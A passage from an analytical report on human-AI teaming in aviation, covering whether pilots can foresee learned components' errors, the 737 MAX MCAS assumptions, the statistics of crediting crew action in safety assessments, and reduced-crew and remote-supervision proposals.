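Pilots already practise engine failures in simulators, so practising with a learned component's errors would be a natural extension. None of these experiments properly tested that kind of training. Bowers' practice round let people try out the agent safely but included no planned failures. Zhang's pilots had seen only two recommendations, both good, before the misleading one.

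The second ship experiment offers weak evidence that feedback helps. Students saw a score after every encounter. They followed correct advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 57% of the time, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they received eight wrong recommendations in about 45 minutes, far more than a pilot using a good sign detector would.

Crews could learn from such errors after a flight. Military teams already hold after-action reviews, in which they replay a mission to find out what went wrong and why. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for people who work with an AI agent in the video game Minecraft. The user replays synchronised videos from both points of view and questions a language model, which answers from a log of the agent's actions.

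The team describes a planned experiment with three sessions of building and review, but reports no results from participants. It also cites earlier work in which language models explained robots' logs clearly but not always accurately. A clear but wrong explanation could make a crew more confident in a false mental model.

One of the Minecraft agents follows a decision tree, so its log can record which branch led to each action. A neural network has no such branches, so a crew could not learn from its log what had caused a missed sign.

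### The dispute over "teammate"

The FAA argues against calling AI a teammate or copilot, partly because describing it as a person obscures who is responsible for its tasks. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task shifts to the system's designer. An AI system cannot be accountable for anything, so it cannot take part in crew resource management, the methods by which crews communicate and share their work. The agency also wants pilots to understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with the system as they could with a colleague.

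The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defends describing people and AI systems as a team. It defines a team by its members' separate roles and their dependence on one another, and points out that people also form good teams with animals. In its view, calling an AI system a teammate does not make it human or give it control. The report also considers it misleading to give AI systems human-like features. It keeps the term "team" so that developers will use decades of research on how teams work.

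This reply addresses the objection about control, since a team can have a clear commander, but not the worry that pilots may attach human expectations to the word however carefully a committee defines it. Experimenters could test this by describing the same system to some crews as a teammate and to others as a tool, then comparing their predictions of its failures. None of the experiments above did this. The FAA's point about responsibility needs no experiment, because the designer remains responsible whatever crews call the system.

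At EASA's Level 2B, the system and the pilot would share both the tasks and an understanding of the situation, so the dispute is about more than terminology. No civil aircraft had such a system when *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) was published. The paper warns that advanced language models can make users feel they are dealing with a person, which would strengthen the impression the FAA wants to avoid.

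Team research has identified one way such a system could fail. The National Academies committee describes an experiment in which a software agent joined people controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages in restricted English but did not anticipate what its partners needed to know, so they had to ask, which caused delays. The people gradually adopted the agent's habits, and coordination across the whole team broke down, which a test of the agent's messages alone would not have revealed.

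### Seven gaps and what has filled them

The committee wrote for the US Air Force, so it concentrated on military teams spread over long distances. It listed seven gaps in research on human-AI teamwork:

| Gap | What the newer experiments add |
|---|---|
| Whether methods from human or human-animal teams suit human-AI teams | Bowers' team tested two ways of getting to know an agent, with mixed results; Gu's team adapted the after-action review but reports no test of it |
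| Teams that stay together for long periods, work far apart and change their structure | Nothing; the experiments took minutes or hours |
| How to divide work and provide backup in such teams | A little, from how Bowers' participants shared risk with one agent |
| How to keep goals aligned in complex teams | Nothing direct |
| A language for people and AI to use instead of natural language | Little; Gu's and Wen's teams used language models that work in ordinary English |
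| How AI can learn to coordinate a complex team | Nothing direct |
| The limits of AI that responds to people's behaviour without understanding their beliefs and intentions | Wen's system responds to estimated workload, but the team did not study this limit |

Language models have changed the fifth gap most, because they handle ordinary English far better than the systems the committee knew. This may make a special language seem less urgent, but the committee also argued that natural language is ambiguous, which is why pilots and controllers use set phrases.

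The committee set two research objectives. One was to develop AI systems' teamwork skills, including offering relevant information without being asked and tailoring answers to each person's job. Zhang's hints are a step towards this, since all the pilots accepted them, but half of the pilots who received only hints still chose Hanover. The other objective, which the cockpit experiments do not address, was to study AI as a coordinator that assigns team members and points out conflicting goals.

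### No accepted measure, pass mark or long study

The experiments are hard to combine because each team measured something different:

| Experiment | Participants | Length | Type of aid | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues | 60 students and faculty | Four 4-minute rounds | Written rules | Three questions about its behaviour |
| Wen and colleagues | 8 licensed pilots | About 2 hours | Trained models | None |
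| Zhang and colleagues | 32 airline pilots | About 90 minutes | Hand-tuned formula | One misleading recommendation |
| Pharmer and colleagues | 72 and 56 students | About 45 minutes each | Formula with planted errors | How often people followed wrong advice |

Only Wen's team used trained models, and it did not test understanding. The only team that asked people to predict an agent's behaviour used an agent that followed written rules. These experiments therefore give no direct evidence on whether pilots can predict what a learned component will do.

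In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) call for standard test environments and measures. They report that an earlier review of 76 studies found that most took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real work. A standard test would have to cover the pattern of an AI system's errors as well as their number, because pilots can learn to anticipate only errors that follow a pattern. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different error patterns affect people's mental models.

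Regulators have no agreed pass mark for the share of a component's failures that a pilot must be able to foresee. Even if they did, a short quiz would not reliably show whether a pilot met it. If passing required at least 18 correct answers out of 20, a pilot who can foresee only 80% of failures would still pass about one time in five. A pilot could also pass without being able to foresee the failure that matters most, so a regulator might require correct answers to certain questions whatever the total score.

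Sessions of an hour or two are also too short to show how habits form. A study of habit formation would have to follow crews through months of correct outputs and then test whether they still caught an error.

None of the four teams changed the system after people had learned it, so the experiments cannot show how a model update affects a crew's understanding. Developers could learn part of the answer without pilots by running the old and new versions on the same test questions. If the new version behaves differently on 4 of 20 questions, a pilot who knew the old version perfectly would get those four wrong. Airlines could tell crews about the four changes, but the people who read cards in Bowers' experiment needed a round or two before they could use the information, and pilots might need several flights.

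## How far can a safety assessment rely on the crew to catch errors?

There is no accepted measure of how well pilots can foresee a learned component's failures, but safety assessments already rely on pilots to deal with failures of conventional equipment. An assessment takes credit for crew action when it treats a failure as less severe, or less likely to end badly, because it assumes the crew will respond. If the crew does not respond as assumed, engineers will have built the equipment to too low a standard.

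### Three checks and no probability

Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the advisory circular on safety assessment, an applicant who wants credit for crew action has to verify three things. The aircraft must indicate the failure in every relevant condition, the crew must recognise the indication, and it must be reasonable to expect the crew to act successfully and in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists review each case, and complex cases may need a simulator or flight test. If the crew can recognise the failure and the workload is not excessive, the applicant may treat the action as done in the analysis. Otherwise the applicant has to change the system or the task.

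The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error, so a safety assessment in effect either assumes the crew will always catch errors or gives it no credit for catching them.

Learned components have trouble with the first check. A detector that misses a "No Entry" sign gives no indication that it has failed. The pilot may still see the sign through the window, but only by keeping a separate lookout, not by responding to an alert. A monitor could flag some errors, but its own reliability would then matter. If a component fails once in 10,000 hours and an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the monitor must miss no more than one failure in 100,000 to keep unannounced failures within 10⁻⁹ per hour (10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵).

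A second rule, section 25.1302, covers the design of the equipment that pilots use. EASA adopted it in 2006, and the FAA followed with *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). Equipment behaviour that matters to the crew must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. The rule excludes reckless and malicious acts, errors under duress, and errors of skill in manual flying.

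"Predictable" here means that the crew can foresee what the equipment will do, and learned components are least predictable in this sense. But the rule, 25.1302, has no numerical threshold. During consultation, the aircraft maker Cessna called its criteria highly subjective, and the FAA replied that guidance and experience would reduce the ambiguity. An applicant can therefore comply with the rule and still not know how often crews will miss a given failure.

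### What Boeing assumed about pilots of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. A high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors could activate MCAS. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

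Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions behind Boeing's assessment:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column.
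- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These were Boeing's standard assumptions for flight controls, and they agreed with FAA guidance.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate a fault that would cause MCAS to move the stabiliser. On a real aeroplane, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the column, and produce alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Airline crews would therefore have several problems to identify at once, instead of the single problem given to the test pilots.

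Three crews met this fault in service:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several nose-down movements, then switched off the electric trim and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in about six minutes, the last few only partly | All 189 on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Switched off the electric trim with the nose still heavy; the recorder suggests it was on again shortly before the crash | All 157 on board died |

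The crews responded in three different ways, and none matched the assumptions. Even the first crew switched the trim back on once, and the problem returned almost immediately.

The rating implied a demanding standard for pilots, which nobody calculated. A major failure condition may occur up to 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. At that rate, if the aeroplane is lost whenever a crew fails to control an activation, the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ allows crews to fail in only one activation out of 10,000. Two of these three crews failed. Investigators examined these flights because of the crashes, so they are not a random sample, but the standard would be believable only if thousands of other crews had handled the same fault without anyone noticing.

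### What changed after the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, accounting for every alert that could accompany a failure, and to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses, and then write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for displays that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts arrive together, and to require that they be installed.

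The FAA approved the modified MAX and new pilot training in November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the next month. One section bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended design unless the applicant has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond (Abbott, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*, 2021). The ban begins once the FAA has issued the regulations the act requires. Another section bars the FAA from handing certification of safety-critical features to manufacturers' own staff until it has verified the assumptions about people (Office of Senator Cantwell, *Title V ACSAA Section By Section*).

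The act also affected who takes part in tests. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA now includes pilots of varying experience from US and foreign airlines when it evaluates the training a new airliner needs. A government committee went further and suggested that 25.1302 should no longer exclude hand-flying errors. That change would matter for a system like MCAS, which works only when a pilot is flying by hand.

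These changes should catch a test as incomplete as Boeing's. But they don't give assessors a failure rate for crews, and the FAA's 2024 circular still lets assessors assume the crew will complete an action that is recognisable and manageable.

### 2,995 trials without a miss

Suppose a learned component makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flight hours, and the safety objective is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The crew may then miss at most one error in 1,000, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The number of flawless trials needed to show this with 95% confidence follows in the same way as the number of failure-free test hours:

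0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999), or 2,995 trials

One miss raises the number to about 4,740. The table shows that smaller tests justify much less credit. Its last column gives the error rate the component alone would need for the pair to meet 10⁻⁷.

| Trials, all successful | Crew miss rate still possible | Component may err at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Once in 6.3 million hours |
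| 20 | 14% | Once in 1.4 million hours |
| 299 | 1% | Once in 100,000 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Once in 10,000 hours |

With no crew, the component would be allowed to err once in 10 million hours, so three perfect trials would relax the requirement by little more than a third. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, reports that the FAA's tests of pilot training usually involve only two or three crews besides the agency's own pilots. Those tests serve a different purpose, but they suggest how many crews regulators consider it practical to test.

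An applicant might try to save money by running 3,000 trials with only 100 crews, 30 trials each. In the extreme case, 1% of crews have a misunderstanding that makes them miss the error every time, and the rest always catch it. The true miss rate is then 1%, ten times the limit, yet a random sample of 100 crews has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including no crew with the misunderstanding and passing with no misses.

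Pilots also learn to expect an error when trials repeat it. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would encounter an error that occurs once in 10,000 hours about every twelve and a half years. In a simulator session with 30 errors, the same pilot would expect more after the second or third. The most useful trial is therefore each crew's first, with the error hidden in an otherwise ordinary flight. One simulator testing four crews a day would need about two years to complete 2,995 such trials, and an update to the component could make the results obsolete.

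Cardosi's team advises treating simulator results as a best case for crew performance, because fatigue, workload, company culture and many other factors affect pilots in service. The team also warns that professional test pilots process information differently from airline pilots, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how airline pilots will behave.

Multiplying the two rates can underestimate how often both the component and the pilot miss something, because whatever confuses the component may also hinder the pilot. In the sign detector example, low sun accounts for one encounter in 100, and the detector misses 60% of signs in low sun and 0.1% otherwise. Suppose the pilot, looking out independently, misses 5% of signs in low sun and 0.1% otherwise. Multiplying their average miss rates suggests that both miss about one sign in 100,000. Calculating each condition separately gives 30 in 100,000,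 nearly all in low sun.

### How long pilots take

An assessment also has to assume a response time. In simulator studies from the early 1980s, reviewed by Cardosi and colleagues, pilots took two or three seconds to notice an urgent message, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to begin doing it. The researchers concluded that designers should allow eight to eleven seconds. Those studies used one type of aircraft, and other tasks give different figures:

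| Situation | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance command, early prototype | 1 to 7 seconds | Simulator |
| Same kind of command, after 40 seconds' notice and repeated exposure | Under 2 seconds on average | Simulator |
| Autopilot levels off unexpectedly | 18 seconds on average, among pilots who understood | Simulator |
| Recognising a bird strike and loss of thrust, then choosing a course of action | 35 seconds | NTSB's working assumption for the Hudson River ditching |

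The first two rows show how much a prepared pilot can differ from an unprepared one, but the prototype had also changed, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

The third row comes from an experiment on surprise. Air traffic control told 16 pilots to speed up and descend, a combination that would have taken the aeroplane past its speed limit, so the automation levelled off instead. Nine pilots did not expect this, and only seven worked out what was happening and reduced speed. When the display pointed out the conflict between the pilot's settings and the autopilot, all of them responded correctly, and faster. The participants came from a French aerospace school and some had only 15 hours' experience with automation, so airline pilots might do better. But the 18-second average leaves out the pilots who never worked out what was happening. If a designer allowed 18 seconds, more than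 half the group would still not have understood in time.

These differences can decide whether a design works. Pai's braking example leaves 85 metres to detect the sign, react and brake, and allows the pilot three seconds to react. Under the FAA's manual on collision avoidance, pilots are expected to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. If the pilot in Pai's example took five seconds, the aeroplane would travel 77 metres before braking began and another 20 while braking, so it would pass the sign even if the detector had recognised it instantly. Three seconds may be fair for a pilot who is already looking ahead with a foot near the brake. The applicant would have to show that it is fair, including for pilots who have heard no warning for months.

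Long quiet periods make a slow response more likely. In an A320 simulator study for EASA, pilots left alone in cruise said they were bored throughout, and 80% of the crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Supervising a component that almost never fails is much the same kind of job.

### Can human reliability analysis supply the number?

The nuclear power industry widely uses human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will fail at a task. In a typical method, the analyst starts with a basic error probability and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, poor displays or lack of time. Suppose the basic probability of missing a warning is one in 1,000, time pressure triples it and unfamiliarity multiplies it by five. The result is 1.5%, fifteen times the rate allowed in the example above. If another analyst multiplies by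 ten for time pressure, the result is 5%. Both estimates could be sensible judgements, but they aren't based on watching crews deal with this component.

Aviation has little data for choosing the factors. In a joint 2002 study, the FAA and industry found no method for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design, and called the existing qualitative methods less than satisfactory. In 2019, the NTSB thought more rigorous methods probably existed by then, but in 2024 Cardosi's team still found no valid way to reliably predict what pilots will do in service. Manufacturers collect response times and error rates during development but rarely publish them.

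GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, has a more modest aim in its *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which sets out how to identify what a qualified crew might do wrongly or leave out in normal and abnormal conditions. Analysts using such a method could have asked how pilots would respond to a stick shaker, two disagreement alerts and a moving trim wheel at once. Raising that question before the first flight would have been very useful, even without an estimate of how likely pilots were to err. For a learned component, however, analysts first need to know how it fails, and developers often can't tell them.

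### One pilot awake in cruise

Manufacturers have proposed flying with fewer pilots while these questions remain open. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly during part of the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip. *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Certification Challenges in Future Single Pilot Operations (SiPO)* (Ziakkas, Suckow and Pechlivanis, 2023) gives the timetable then in circulation, with eMCO starting in 2025 and single-pilot flights in 2030.

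EASA commissioned a study of whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots, published as *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres listed what two pilots do in situations such as a fuel leak, smoke or a passenger's heart attack, and asked what would change with only one. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an A320 simulator, concentrated on sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the other, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flight and failures. In the concept they tested, one pilot would be alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time for the other to wake and be briefed.

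They found these main obstacles:

- **Waking up.** People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after sleep. The experiments showed no effect on how crews handled emergencies, but few pilots took part. Several said they would not sit out a fixed recovery period in an emergency, especially as captain.
- **Collapse of the pilot flying.** In a 1971 study, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle incapacitation. No instrument could detect every kind as well as a second pilot.
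- **Cross-checking.** One pilot chose the wrong diversion airport during a medical emergency and corrected it only after the other pilot returned.
- **Loss of cabin pressure.** At 35,000 feet a person stays usefully conscious for 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand and put on a mask in that time.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots need one about every two hours.

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. They based this as much on missing evidence as on danger, because manufacturers had not given them enough detail to judge whether the systems meant to replace the second pilot would work. But the burden of proof lies with those who want the change.

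The study's figure for sudden, complete incapacitation is about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is a rate per flight hour, and the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ applies, the autopilot and the sleeping pilot together must save the flight in at least 999 of 1,000 cases. Showing this in trials would again take 2,995 successes, each with a pilot who had really been asleep.

### Manufacturers, unions and regulators

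According to EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, the case for eMCO is that newer systems are more resilient and support pilots better, so one pilot could manage a phase of flight that is usually quiet. Long-haul flights could then carry fewer pilots. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) objects that the proposal removes highly qualified safety professionals and is meant to stretch the limits on pilots' working hours. Those limits also affect the economics. Rutten's team assumed they would stay the same and, on that assumption, expected no economic benefit.

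After the study, EASA paused work on rules for reduced crews until cockpits have systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and take over safely, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. The international pilots' federation welcomed the findings but called them "not a final verdict" in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Airbus will probably continue its research anyway, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*.

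In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck technology. The commitments listed in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) do not include flying airliners with fewer pilots. More automation could still change what the two pilots do, and for each new function, assessors will have to ask again how much credit to give the crew for catching errors.

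### One supervisor for several aircraft

EASA's newest concept paper on AI goes beyond reduced crews and also covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. One person might supervise several drones, and perhaps one day several cargo aeroplanes, and step in when one raises an alert.

The supervisor's availability now becomes part of the safety case. Suppose each aircraft needs attention once every ten hours, for ten minutes. It then occupies the supervisor for about one-sixtieth of the time. If alerts arrive independently, the chance that the supervisor is already busy with another aircraft grows quickly:

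| Aircraft per supervisor | Chance that the supervisor is busy when an alert arrives |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 27% |

If alerts need an immediate answer and the supervisor may miss no more than one in 1,000, even two aircraft are too many for a supervisor who makes no mistakes. Two aircraft would meet that limit only if each raised an alert less than about once every 167 hours.

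Alerts from different aircraft will not always be independent. Ten aircraft with the same trained network may all fly into the same low sun, or lose satellite navigation in the same area. If one remote supervisor spent ten minutes on each, the last aircraft would wait an hour and a half. A remote supervisor also cannot feel vibration or smell smoke, has to work out what is happening on an aircraft they were not focused on a minute earlier, and depends on a radio link that may fail.

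This matters much less if the aircraft can wait. A small drone that hovers or lands by itself when uncertain may need its supervisor only to decide what happens next. An aeroplane on final approach cannot pause, so it needs an automatic backup that can climb away and keep flying.

### Leaving the crew out of the calculation

If an aircraft must be able to cope when its supervisor is busy, one might ask why any safety case should count on a person. A manufacturer could keep two pilots in the cockpit but give them no credit in the safety assessment for catching errors. The equipment and its automatic backups would then have to meet the safety objective alone, and any errors the pilots caught would add to the safety margin.

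The 737 MAX is the best argument for not relying on the crew. If the safety assessment had not counted on pilots to respond correctly, it would have had to classify an unwanted MCAS activation that could end in a crash as catastrophic instead of major. The rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so Boeing could not have used a design that one faulty sensor could set off, however well pilots performed in the simulator. Engineers can also develop an automatic backup to a known level of assurance and test it millions of times, whereas pilots might come to expect the fault.

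One objection is that the standard may be impossible to meet. A camera system that had to meet 10⁻⁷ by itself could not be certified with present methods, and pilots might lose a useful second check of the runway. This objection is weaker for equipment that only adds a warning, such as the sign detector, because pilots already look out for signs and the assessment rates a missed warning as minor. But that rating still relies on the crew, even if the calculation leaves them out. If pilots stop looking for signs because the detector is usually right, a missed warning is no longer minor.

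A deeper objection is that a safety case covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and pilots sometimes save an aeroplane from others. The first Lion Air crew to face a faulty MCAS activation had never read about the system and still landed safely. When the FAA issued 25.1302, it credited crews with assessing complex situations and making reasoned decisions. If a company showed on paper that its aircraft was safe without pilots, it might then propose removing them, and its calculations would not show the loss of this protection. Pilots also cause accidents, and nobody has measured whether their rescues outnumber their errors in aircraft with learned components.

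The objections are good reasons to keep pilots on board, but they do not provide the missing evidence needed to credit pilots with catching errors. That evidence is easiest to obtain where a failure is obvious and leaves minutes to respond, as when an advisory system recommends a poor cruising altitude. If a component fails without alerting the crew a few seconds before the aeroplane reaches an occupied runway, the pilot may still prevent the collision, but an assessor has no sound basis for assuming so.
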